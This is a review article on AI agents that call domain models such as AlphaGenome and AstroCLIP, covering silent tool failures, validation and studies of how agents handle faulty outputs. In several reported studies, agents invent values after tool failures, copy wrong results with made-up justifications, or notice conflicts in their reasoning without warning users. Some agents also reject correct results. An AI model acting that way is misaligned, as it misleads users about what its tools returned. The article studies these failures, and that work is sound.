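# When AI agents call domain models: failures, error handling and output validation

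## How an agent calls a domain model, and where the call can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. At each turn the language model (the agent's backbone model) chooses an action, such as searching a database or running a program, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Some of the programs that agents run are domain models, which are built for a single field or task and may be trained predictors or simulators. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence, classifiers look for signs of disease in chest X-rays, and interatomic potentials estimate the energy of an arrangement of atoms. A domain model usually takes a sequence, an image or a table of numbers in a fixed format, rather than instructions in ordinary language, and returns a structure, a label or a score.

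An agent uses a domain model through a tool call, which is a single request to outside software and its result. A wrapper is the code that passes inputs to the tool and results back to the agent, and it may drop part of either. Many wrappers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in late 2024. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP to the USB standard for computer devices, because a developer wraps a model once and any compatible agent can use it.

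The quality of the wrapping affects the answers. In *Paper2Agent*, Miao, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe software that turns the code behind a research paper into MCP tools. They tried it on AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how changes in DNA alter gene activity, and gave three agents 15 questions from AlphaGenome's own tutorial. The agent with the wrapped tools answered all 15 correctly. Claude Code, a programming agent that had AlphaGenome's code but no wrapped tools, answered 9, and Biomni, a general biomedical agent, answered 6. On 15 new questions, the scores were 15, 12 and 9. An answer counted as correct if it matched what AlphaGenome returns when a person runs it by hand, so the test did not measure whether AlphaGenome was right about the biology.

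### Why agents delegate

Much scientific data is not text, and a language model can work on it only after someone converts it to text. *Heterogeneous Scientific Foundation Model Collaboration* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem and builds a framework, Eywa, around it. In Eywa, the language model interprets the task and decides whether to call a domain model. If it does, one component translates the task into settings for the domain model, which then runs on the data in its native format. A second component converts the output into a form the language model can read.

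Write R* for the lowest expected loss that any agent of a given type can reach over a range of tasks. The theorem is then:

R*(language model with a domain model) < R*(language model alone)

An agent with access to a domain model can choose not to call it and do whatever a language-only agent does, so its best loss cannot be higher than the language-only agent's. The proof that it is strictly lower relies on an assumption called the "domain advantage", which is that the domain model has a lower expected loss on the domain-specific part of the input than any language model that reads the same data as text. Using the domain model for that part and leaving the rest unchanged therefore lowers the total loss.

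Nearly everything therefore depends on the assumption, which Li and colleagues support with an argument from information theory. Let X be the data, T(X) the text version and Y the quantity to predict. Under squared error, the expected error of the best possible prediction from the text exceeds that of the best possible prediction from the data by exactly the average of (E[Y|X] − E[Y|T(X)])², and later reasoning cannot recover the difference. This is correct, but it applies only where the text loses relevant information. Writing out fifty numbers in full loses nothing, so the gap is zero. If a domain model still does better on them, it is because the model is a better forecaster.

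In one of the paper's case studies, the task was to forecast the next ten values of a series of 50 normalised NASDAQ measurements. The language-only agent returned a table in the right format that just repeated the last value. The Eywa agent passed the series to Chronos, a time-series forecasting model, and formatted the forecast it returned.

Across 200 tasks from the physical, life and social sciences, access to Chronos and to TabPFN, a model for tables, raised the average score from 0.6154 to 0.6558 on a scale from 0 to 1 and cut the text the language model processed by about 30%. The gain was modest, and the agent ran on a small language model, gpt-5-nano. Experts had already matched each task to a domain model, so the agent never had to choose. In another version, a language model chose between the two domain models and scored 0.6746, about level with the 0.6761 of a multi-agent system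 configured by experts, but it had only those two to choose from.

Cai and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence that the domain advantage needs checking task by task. In several studies of predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, simple linear models, or even the plain average of the training data, match or beat large biological models. An agent that can write code can fit a linear model itself, and the theorem doesn't cover that alternative, because it compares Eywa only with language models reading text. Apparent gains can also mislead. BioReason, which feeds the internal representations of a DNA model into a language model (a closer coupling than a tool call), raised accuracy at classifying genetic variants as harmful or harmless from 49% to 80%. But a later control found BioReason as accurate with shuffled biological inputs as with intact ones, so the source of the gain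 is in doubt.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues make a further assumption that matters more here. They assume that the interface does no harm, meaning that whenever the agent calls the domain model, the expected loss of the final answer is no higher than the domain model's own. Most of what follows is about how that assumption fails.

### The five steps of a call

A call has five steps: choose the model, prepare the input, run the model, read the output and use it. We can follow these steps in an example from Miao and colleagues, who asked their AlphaGenome agent why a G-to-T change in one DNA letter on chromosome 1 is associated with different levels of LDL cholesterol.

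The agent first has to pick a tool, mostly from short written descriptions, and it may pick none. Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, tested agents on invoice processing and found that small language models failed mainly at this point. In about 68% of 200 failures sampled from three small models, the agent wrote a plausible reply in prose without calling the tool. GPT-4.1 and a 32-billion-parameter open model completed every task, so this error may become rarer as language models improve. Better language models are less likely to fix a second error, which is choosing a domain model that fits the topic but not the question. Tool descriptions cover what a tool does but seldom where it fails. For example, AlphaFold2 largely fails to predict the structural damage that a destabilising single mutation does to a protein, as Cai and colleagues note, yet an agent that runs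 it on such a mutation will get back a complete and tidy structure.

The agent must then supply the model's input, which for the cholesterol question includes the position, both DNA letters, the species, the tissue and the length of surrounding sequence. It can make unit and preprocessing errors at this step. If it gives atomic coordinates in nanometres to a model that expects ångströms, the atoms will be ten times too close together, but the model may well return an energy anyway. Small differences in how a value is written can do as much damage. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four versions of one query to a commercial data service, asking for people of a given seniority in companies of a given size. With the size range written "51,200", as the service expects, the query returned 28,417 results. With "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size range at all.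 With "vice_president" in place of "vp", it returned none. All four responses had HTTP status code 200, which indicates success, and no error field.

The model then runs, and it may crash or time out. It may also run normally on an input outside its applicability domain, the range of inputs for which someone has established its accuracy. For example, AlphaGenome reads about a million DNA letters at a time, so a single input can't capture regulation that acts over longer distances. The more general name for the problem is distribution shift, which means that the data a model receives differ from the data its developers trained or tested it on. Protein databases overrepresent a few well-studied branches of life, so a protein from another branch is a shifted input even though its file looks like any other. According to Cai and colleagues, few developers of biological models report whether their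 models can signal that a query falls outside their range.

A model still makes ordinary prediction errors inside its applicability domain. A classifier that is right nine times in ten is wrong about one time in ten, even when nothing has malfunctioned. A stated confidence helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence should be correct.

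The output then travels back through the wrapper, and some of it may not arrive. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026), an audit of the scientific tools in a library called ToolUniverse, gives the example of a service that holds 10,000 matching records but returns only the first 1,000, which the agent then describes as "the records". The agent can also misread output that arrives whole. In one of the audit's tests, an agent received scores from ChIP-Atlas, a database of where proteins bind to DNA, and took them for a general measure of confidence. The scores were −10·log10(Q), where Q is a measure of statistical significance that falls as the evidence gets stronger. On that scale 50 means Q = 0.00001 and 100 means Q = 0.0000000001, so a score of 100 does not mean twice the confidence of a score of 50. AlphaGenome's scores can be misread in a similar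 way. A quantile score of 0.99982 means that the predicted effect of a DNA change is near the extreme compared with other changes, not that there is a 99.98% probability that the gene in question causes anything.

Finally, the agent uses, or appears to use, the output it has read. When asked about cholesterol, the AlphaGenome agent named the gene *SORT1*, citing its score of 0.99982 and its known role in the release of cholesterol-carrying particles. Two neighbouring genes, *CELSR2* and *PSRC1*, had scored higher, at 0.99998. Miao and colleagues present this as a strength, because a user can re-examine a published interpretation with a single prompt. Cai and colleagues are more critical, and their view is more convincing. Experiments have established *SORT1* as the causal gene, so the answer was right. But grading only the gene's name would miss that the agent went against its own tool's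 ranking and reported that the genetic change reduces *SORT1* activity, when experiments show an increase.

### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure produces a visible sign, such as an error message or a timeout. A silent failure is a call that appears to succeed but returns something wrong, incomplete or unfit for the task. Singh and colleagues add the condition that neither the agent nor the user is told of the limitation. Software engineers often use a narrower definition that counts only responses that do not answer the request as sent, such as a search that ignores a filter. The broader definition suits domain models better because a confident wrong prediction does answer the request but is no easier for the agent to notice.

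*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that someone who later relies on an agent's output can recover from an honest report that the data is unavailable, but not from an invented value that nobody has flagged. In the experiments in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), how often agents asserted values that their tools had not returned depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the call as failed.

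When a call fails with an error, error handling determines what happens next: the agent, or the code around it, repeats the call, switches to another tool or tells the user that it has no result. People often confuse this with output validation, which checks the result of an apparently successful call against rules, data or another method before anyone uses it. Even excellent error handling doesn't protect a system against silent failures, because they produce no error to trigger it.

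Validation can catch a wrong count that looks believable. Suppose a database holds samples from 120 women, 30 of whom smoke, and the service ignores the filter for smoking. A query for women who smoke returns 120, and so does every retry. A second query, for women who do not smoke, also returns 120. The two counts should add up to 120, the total number of women, but they add up to 240, so at least one must be wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes checks of this sort built into the code that runs an agent's tool calls. The code withheld any count that failed a check. Across seven open language models, wrong answers under silent faults fell from 74.0% to 1.7%. The agents mostly answered that the count could not be determined, rather than finding the right one. Declining to give or use a result because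 it is too unreliable is called abstention.

Few domain models produce output that can be checked this cleanly. A predicted protein structure or binding strength doesn't have to satisfy a sum, so validation has to rely on weaker evidence, such as physical rules, a second model, a measurement, a test of whether the input resembles the training data, or a prediction interval (a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability).

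### Errors over several calls

Scientific tasks often need several calls in a row, and small error rates add up. Suppose that each of five calls is silently wrong 5% of the time, a round number chosen for the arithmetic, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so about 23% of runs contain at least one silent error. With ten calls the share of clean runs drops to 60%, and with twenty to 36%. To keep five-call runs clean 95% of the time, each call would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time.

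Errors in real chains of calls are not independent, partly because the output of one call becomes the input of the next. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks with many tools, agents never passed an explicit error message on as an input to a later call. But when a tool silently returned a plausible wrong value, they treated it as evidence and based further calls on it. Singh and colleagues describe a related effect, in which a harmless limitation becomes a more serious error later in the chain. For example, a tool caps the number of results it returns, and a later step presents those results as complete.

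If each call has a 5% error rate when its inputs are correct, the chance that all five calls are right is 77%, whether or not errors spread from one call to the next. Spreading does affect how often the fifth result is right, and that is usually the result the user sees. If errors are independent, the fifth result is right 95% of the time. If every error carries through to all later calls, it is right only 77% of the time.

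Calls can also fail together because they share a cause, such as the same faulty wrapper or the same unfamiliar molecule. In an extreme case, a model is always wrong about 5% of molecules and always right about the rest. If an agent calls it five times about one molecule, all five results are right in 95% of runs, compared with 77% if errors were independent, and all five are wrong in the other 5%. The wrong results may also agree with each other, in which case an agent that repeats a call to check it won't detect the error.

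## Faulty calculators and detectors: whether language models notice a wrong output

An agent that can't rely on repeated calls to expose an error has to judge the result itself. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test of whether language models can do this. The researchers broke tools on purpose, a method called fault injection, so they always knew which outputs were wrong.

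### A calculator that returns wrong answers

The models had to solve 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations. The prompt showed the problem and a calculator's result. In the broken condition, Sun and colleagues altered that result by replacing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. A correct answer of 25, for example, could become 21, 205 or −25. The prompt included no error message.

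The table shows the percentage of problems each model answered correctly. "Step by step" means the model was prompted to write out its reasoning first.

| Model | No tool, step by step | Correct tool | Broken tool | Broken tool, step by step | Broken tool, step by step, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80 | 99 | 23 | 46 | 81 |
| GPT-4 | 89 | 98 | 76 | 86 | 89 |
| Command-R | 52 | 86 | 16 | 29 | 42 |
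| Command-R+ | 76 | 94 | 57 | 60 | 84 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90 | 98 | 84 | 93 | 95 |

With a broken calculator, all five models did worse than they had with no calculator. They tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it. Part of the drop comes from the prompts, though, because the models reasoned step by step when they had no calculator. When they also reasoned step by step with the broken calculator, GPT-4 lost only 3 points and Gemini-1.5 lost nothing.

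The last column shows the results after adding a short warning that the tool can give incorrect answers and that the model should verify them. With the warning, four of the five models did at least as well as with no tool. Sun and colleagues also tried adding a confidence score or a checklist, but neither was consistently better than the plain warning. Models would rarely get either kind of help in practice, because the score came from comparing the displayed result with the right answer, and the checklist named the kinds of error the researchers had introduced.

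In a second version, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's result, and half the results were correct. Without a warning, accuracy ranged from 62% for Command-R to 92% for GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5. The larger models could often tell that a result was wrong even on problems they had failed to solve. The number of changed characters predicted rejection better than the numerical size of the error, and rejections fell sharply when the correct answer was above a million.

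### Sources of error and ways to recover

Sun and colleagues also classify wrong tool outputs by cause, which may be a wrong input, missing information about the tool's surroundings (its context), or a mistake by the tool itself. If the input or context is at fault, the agent can refine it and call the tool again, which works best when an error message shows what to fix. If the tool is at fault, the agent has to improve it, for example by combining several predictions, or replace it. In either case, the agent must first detect the error and work out where it came from.

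Some errors are harmless. Let o be the tool's output, o* the correct output and d(o, o*) the distance between them. An error needs attention only if

d(o, o*) > ε

where ε is the largest deviation that does not affect the task. A robot that has to fetch a tomato will fail if its object detector labels the tomato an apple, but a mislabelled loaf of bread makes no difference.

The second experiment used ALFRED, a simulation of a robot doing household tasks. The object detector was a trained model, and a conventional algorithm planned the robot's next action. Both tools made mistakes without being deliberately broken. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 Pro saw the robot's camera image, its task and a tool's output, and had to accept or reject the output. Sun and colleagues scored them by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the cases it looks for and is usually right when it reports one. The best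 scores were 69 out of 100 on the detector's outputs and 65 on the planner's. The warning that had helped so much with the calculator changed F1 by two points or less in seven of eight comparisons. The samples were small, with 214 detector outputs and 490 planned actions.

### Why arithmetic is a favourable case

Sun and colleagues use 120 × 131 as an example. The answer must be positive, larger than 100 × 131 = 13,100 and a multiple of ten. Because 120 is a multiple of three, the answer must be too, and so must the sum of its digits. The correct answer, 15,720, passes all of these tests (1 + 5 + 7 + 2 + 0 = 15). A result of −15,720 has the wrong sign, 1,572 is too small and 15,723 doesn't end in zero. 15,730 passes the other tests, but its digits add up to 16. If these checks don't settle whether an output is correct, a model can do the multiplication itself.

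Suppose an agent asks a domain model how much a single mutation weakens a protein. The domain model returns 1.2 kilocalories per mole, when a laboratory would measure 3.1 (both numbers are invented for the example). The agent may know that effects of a few kilocalories per mole are common, so it could reject a result of 300, but not 1.2, which is as ordinary a value as 3.1. It can't check the last digit, as it could with a calculator's output, and it can't work out the answer by hand, which is why it called the domain model.

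Experiments on general knowledge also suggest that agents are worse at catching errors about things they don't know. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted errors in what 14 newer models received from web searches, from a tool that runs code and from a second language model that summarised documents. The agents repeated planted errors more often about facts that change quickly than about facts that never change, and more often about papers published after their training than about earlier ones. When agents answered questions about a long document from another model's report on it, they adopted 94.7% of the planted errors on average. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes that faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a web search nearly always returns something. Most domain models, like web search, tend to return a result rather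 than an error message.

### Loud and quiet failures in newer agents

Sun and colleagues showed each model one output and asked about it. An agent in use has to notice a bad result during a longer task, and may then fail to fix it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured noticing and fixing separately. Six models carried out 24 tasks in simulated software, such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel booking service, in 1,920 runs. In most runs, one tool call went wrong. Three of the four faults were loud: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a corrupted value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

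Kraishan coded three outcomes:

- **Detection** meant that the agent treated the result as a problem. A second language model judged this from the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there had been a fault. It agreed with a human coder in 85.9% of the cases that both had coded.
- **Replanning** meant that the agent's next action differed from the one that had failed.
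- **Recovery** meant that the software ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Because agents behave somewhat randomly, even two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

Agents detected 91.3% of loud failures and 58.8% of corrupted values. The three loud faults were within a point of each other, although each called for a different response, which suggests that agents were reacting to the error message. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free cases where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections of corrupted values may have been lucky. If false reports are equally likely when a value is corrupted, and independent of real detection, the share of corrupted values that agents really caught is

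1 − (1 − 0.588)/(1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44

This is only a rough correction, but it puts real detection below half.

A missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%. Recovery after a corrupted value was 60.4%, close to the 63.3% for fault-free runs. This doesn't show that agents noticed the wrong value, because an agent that reads a wrong number and reports it to the user still leaves the software in the correct state.

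Kraishan also compared reasoning models, which deliberate at length before answering, with instruction-tuned models of the same family. Across the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen pairs, the reasoning models detected faults 9.3 points less often but replanned, meaning they changed their next action, 10.4 points more often. Recovery did not differ reliably. Only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference in both detection and replanning. The DeepSeek reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Three pairs are too few for a general conclusion about reasoning models.

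Yang and colleagues tested two Qwen models with and without reasoning, and in both, reasoning reduced the adoption of planted errors from all three tools. With the code tool, for example, it cut adoption by the larger model from 37.9% to 19.2%. These results seem to differ from Kraishan's, but the two studies may be compatible. Kraishan counted a fault as detected only if the agent mentioned it, and a model can identify a conflict in its reasoning without telling the user. In Yang and colleagues' tests, when the two Qwen reasoning models passed on a wrong calculation, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a planted error from a search or a calculation warned the user about it.

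### What still holds from 2024

The main result of 2024 holds for newer models. Yang and colleagues gave 14 models arithmetic problems and multiplied or divided the code tool's output by a random factor, sometimes also flipping the sign. Without a tool, the models solved 85.3% of the problems on average. When the tool's result was off by at most a factor of two, they adopted it in 33.5% of the cases that they could solve alone. This rate ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano. In a smaller test with web search, the stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also adopted roughly half of the plausible planted errors. In a pilot study of medical imaging agents, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), every model tested was less accurate with a corrupted tool than with no tool.

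Models still catch obvious errors more easily. Those that Yang and colleagues tested adopted fewer wrong results when the error was larger or the sign was wrong. The advantage of larger models is now less consistent. They generally adopted fewer wrong results, but with the code tool, the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS adopted slightly more than the 20-billion-parameter version.

Sun and colleagues may have underestimated the problem, because they put the calculator's result in the prompt. Six of the newer models adopted 40.2% of wrong results when they received them through a real call to the code tool, but 1.8% when the same outputs appeared in the prompt as information from the user. The two conditions also differed in other ways, including access to tools, so the wording alone may not explain the gap.

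### Warnings in the prompt

The finding that a short warning is enough has held up least well. When Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, detection of corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Yang and colleagues had more success telling models to verify conflicting results through further tool calls, which reduced adoption of wrong calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%. With web search, adoption fell only from 75.4% to 70.0%.

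A longer prompt did better in ToolMaze, a test from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The prompt warned agents that tools might fail and outlined what to do about it. When a tool silently returned a wrong result once and then worked normally, the prompt raised the share of tasks completed from 6.75% to 43.25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 5.75% to 27.75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models completed over 70% of the same tasks when nothing went wrong, so the prompt closed only part of the gap.

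Telling an agent what to do about a suspicious result may help more than only warning it. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) used an automatic checker that attached notes to suspicious results in ToolMaze. The checker applied rules learned from fault-free runs, such as "a price is always positive". Notes that only warned the agent did not change task completion, but adding a list of other tools to try raised it by 11.4 percentage points. Four models completed 28.1% of tasks with silent faults when given the full notes, compared with 10.9% without notes. In both cases, the system prompt had told the agents to inspect unexpected outputs.

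### The cost of suspicion

An agent that doubts its tools will also reject correct results. In Sun and colleagues' accept-or-reject test, warnings and other cues made the smaller models reject far too many results. When the models reasoned step by step, most of their errors were rejections of correct results, usually because they had miscopied the problem while redoing it. In the household task, the models often rejected correct object detections.

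Some of the newer prompts have a similar drawback. When Yang and colleagues told agents to compare results with what they already knew, accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling agents to verify results through further calls caused no such drop. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models that write and run code to solve mathematics problems. In every combination of model and test they examined, at least 15% of the wrong answers came from the model ignoring a correct result in favour of its own reasoning.

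False alarms matter more when tools are rarely wrong. Suppose that 5% of calls are silently wrong, as in the earlier example. Out of 1,000 calls, an agent with Kraishan's detection rates would report a problem with about 29 of the 50 wrong results and about 255 of the 950 correct ones, so about nine in ten of its reports would be false alarms.

Automatic checks can be much more selective. Panthi and Abdelfattah's checker flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results, which in the same example gives about 40 real alarms and 13 false ones. But its notes could also do harm. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, with and without the checker, they turned five failed tasks into successes and caused five others to fail.

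The checker was also much worse at catching errors that its rules didn't anticipate. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested it on faults modelled on real incidents and written by someone who had not seen the rules, and it caught only about 46% of them. In one set of these runs, it caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 faults hidden in plausible text. A prediction of 1.2 kilocalories per mole where the true value is 3.1 would not break such a rule either.

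## Models for galaxies, DNA and RNA: choosing, operating and declining a domain model

A domain model that works properly can still produce a wrong result if the agent prepares its input data badly. An agent can also be wrong to use a domain model at all, because its own backbone model would do better. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested for both problems with four tasks from astronomy and genomics. The agents had no ready-made tool for calling a domain model. Each worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which held several published domain models, each with a short README that named it and linked to its paper and code. The agent had to pick a model, prepare the data, write the code to run the model and submit a file of answers.

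### The four tasks

In the galaxy task, the agent must estimate the redshifts of 20 galaxies from their images and a catalogue of 126,907 other galaxies with known redshifts. Redshift is the stretching of a galaxy's light, which astronomers use to estimate its distance. The domain model, AstroCLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar galaxies get similar embeddings. To get a redshift from AstroCLIP's output, the agent can find the catalogue galaxies whose embeddings are closest to the new galaxy's and average their redshifts. In *AstroCLIP* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, this method beat a neural network trained specifically to estimate redshift from images.

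In the DNA task, the agent has to identify which of 613 short human sequences are promoters, the regions where a cell starts reading a gene. DNABERT-2 learned general patterns from the DNA of many species, but its developers did not train the released version to recognise promoters, so the agent has to train it further on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning.

The RNA task is to predict which letters in each of 300 sequences pair up when the molecule folds. RiNALMo, an RNA language model (Penić, Vlašić and colleagues, *RiNALMo*, 2024), predicts which pairs of letters are in contact. The agent must then turn these predictions into a valid structure, in which no letter has more than one partner.

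The last task is a set of 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy. The domain model is AstroSage-8B, a small language model trained on astronomy papers. General language models have since surpassed it, so the agent should answer the questions itself instead of calling AstroSage-8B.

| Task | Measure | Backbone alone | Domain model | Agents' mean | Runs completed | Completed runs below the minimum bar |
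|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift (AstroCLIP) | R² | −2.701 | 0.753 | −0.109 | 76.3% | 53.8% |
| Promoters (DNABERT-2) | MCC | −0.030 | 0.746 | 0.625 | 89.3% | 0.5% |
| RNA folding (RiNALMo) | F1 | 0.000 | 0.735 | 0.628 | 61.7% | 8.7% |
| Astronomy questions (AstroSage-8B) | Accuracy | 0.967 | 0.671 | 0.685 | 95.3% | 4.7% |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The minimum bar is slightly above the score of a trivial answer, such as a random guess. The incomplete runs ran out of time before submitting anything.

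Wiedmann and colleagues varied five settings:

- the information in the prompt, which was either nothing extra, the name of the relevant domain model, the name plus instructions for loading and calling it, or all of that plus a full recipe for the task
- reasoning, which the agent either did not write, wrote and discarded after each step, or wrote and kept
- verification, where the prompt either did not mention checking, asked the agent to check its answer, also asked for an expected score and evidence, or also told it not to submit without convincing evidence
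- time, which was 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- the backbone model, which was one of three Qwen3.5 models with 35, 122 or 397 billion parameters

This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. With five runs of each configuration on each task, the main experiment had 8,640 runs.

### How a useless prediction can close most of the gap

To compare tasks with different measures, Wiedmann and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the backbone model and the domain model that an agent closed:

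G = (S − B)/(R − B)

Here S is the agent's score, B is the score of the backbone model alone, and R is the score the researchers got by running the domain model themselves. G is 0 if the agent does no better than its backbone model and 1 if it matches the domain model. It is defined only where the domain model is better, so it leaves out the astronomy questions. For redshift, the mean is

G = (−0.109 + 2.701)/(0.753 + 2.701) = 2.592/3.454 ≈ 0.75

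Despite a G of 0.75, the agents' predictions were worse on average than giving every galaxy the average redshift. That guess has an R² of 0 and perfect predictions have an R² of 1, while the agents' mean R² was −0.109. Always guessing the average would have given G = 2.701/3.454 ≈ 0.78, higher than the agents' score. Both values of G are high because the backbone model's own guesses were very poor.

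The minimum bar for redshift was an R² of 0.25, and 53.8% of completed runs did not meet it. All of these runs ended with a submitted answer, so they are silent failures in the sense used earlier. The researchers excluded seven runs with extreme errors, which would have lowered the mean R² further.

Results also varied a lot by chance. In the three tasks where G is defined, differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores among runs that passed the threshold. One good run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good.

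### Mistakes in running a model

Agents had little trouble choosing the right model when one was available. In the redshift, promoter and RNA tasks, they ran the correct domain model in 95% to 99% of runs and each of the other models in at most 1%. The redshift task offered only two models, but agents did about as well in the genomics tasks, which offered four.

Preparing the galaxy images was harder. According to the recipe that some agents received, AstroCLIP needs images that have been cropped and given an arcsinh stretch, which compresses very bright values. Without this preparation, the model still returns embeddings, but they are nearly the same for every galaxy, so the closest matches in the catalogue mean little. The README does not mention the preparation. *AstroCLIP*, the model's paper, describes a different procedure, in which the images are cropped, then the mean is subtracted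 and the result is divided by the standard deviation. It also describes embeddings of 512 numbers, whereas the version in the sandbox returns 1,024. An agent could therefore follow the paper carefully and still prepare the images wrongly. The right code comes with the model's software, but the agent has to find it.

AstroCLIP also has a bug that makes it crash on a single image. The crash is easy to notice, and the agent can avoid it by sending two images at once.

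Wiedmann and colleagues found that about nine in ten completed redshift runs failed to meet the bar when agents had no extra information, and that none failed when agents had the full recipe. Bad preparation may not account for the whole difference, because the recipe also contained code for averaging the redshifts of similar galaxies. The paper does not report how many runs had bad preparation.

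Another possible mistake is to use an untrained part of a model. To classify sequences with DNABERT-2, the agent has to add a final layer that turns the model's output into a yes or no. That layer starts with random values, but the program still gives an answer for every sequence if the agent skips fine-tuning. Wiedmann and colleagues mention untrained parts as an example in the instructions for a language model that classified the agents' behaviour, but they don't report how often agents used them. The mistake was probably rare in submitted promoter predictions, because it would usually give an MCC near 0, and only 0.5% of completed runs scored below the threshold of 0.1. Some agents also looked up similarly named but wrong versions of DNABERT-2 online.

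### Why agents did not decline AstroSage

The backbone model alone answered 96.7% of the 152 astronomy questions correctly, while AstroSage answered 67.1%. Yet the agents used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs, and they averaged 68.5%. They would have answered about 43 more questions correctly if they had ignored AstroSage.

The result was similar across several model families. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 67.9%, and Step-3.7-Flash, an open model, averaged 67.7%. Qwen models improved slightly with size, from 62.6% for the smallest to 71.5% for the largest, which is still about 25 points below the backbone's own score.

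Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that agents may assume a specialist model is better than a general one. An experiment in *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) partly supports this. It gave agents a different kind of domain model, a graph neural network that predicts a paper's subject from a network of citations. Agents running on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave the same answer as the graph model 97.6% to 99.2% of the time. They could also request an anomaly score, described to them as a sign that the graph model was more likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases they made only one call.

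However, the agents in that experiment were mostly reasonable to defer to the network, which was right more often than the agent working alone. On the easiest group of papers, the network's accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.42 for the agent. Wang and Vemuri argue that the agents passed up better alternatives, citing a simple lookup of neighbouring papers' subjects that reached 0.81 on the same group, but the agents that had the network did not have the lookup. The astronomy questions provide stronger evidence of misplaced trust, because the better alternative there was the agent's own backbone model.

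The near-total agreement was also partly specific to Qwen. Agents built on Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B agreed with the network on only 53% and 60% of papers. Their accuracy was 0.32 and 0.36, compared with 0.49 for the network alone, so they were no better at judging its answers. It is also unclear whether trust grows with model size. The Qwen2.5 agents' agreement with the network rose from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at 7 billion, but *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) found that larger models relied less on outdated conclusions in inherited notes.

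Wiedmann and colleagues also suggest that agents explore too little and never try answering the questions themselves. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which they gave agents a scoring tool that reported how accurate their current answers were. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model used the tool at least once in 92% of astronomy runs, but its accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.5%. A score of about 70% does not look bad without a comparison, which the agents could have got by answering the questions directly and scoring those answers too.

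The set-up may have discouraged agents from declining AstroSage. The system prompt told them that tasks might need "domain expertise you might not already have" and that they should consult authoritative sources rather than guess. It also said that the models in the sandbox might not be relevant, and agents could submit an answer without naming a model. Declining was allowed but awkward. The prompt told agents to look at a sample of any large data file and write code to process the rest. A script can send 152 questions to AstroSage, but the agents had no tool for sending them to their own backbone model. To decline AstroSage, an agent had to read the questions into its context and write the answers itself.

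When the prompt did not name AstroSage, agents still used it in almost all runs and averaged 69.9%, so the more direct invitations to use it don't explain the result. Giving agents a simple way to query their own backbone model would help separate the effect of the set-up from that of deference.

Agents also make unnecessary calls to tools that aren't domain models. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave language models school mathematics problems and the option of using tools. Six models accessed through commercial services called tools almost as often on easy problems (0.53 calls per problem) as on hard ones (0.58). On the easy problems, average accuracy fell from 93.2% without tools to 86.4% with them. That drop probably overstates the harm, because the researchers appear to have used the same tool-free scores to decide which problems were easy. Some of those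 high scores would have been luck, so accuracy would tend to fall on a second attempt even without tools.

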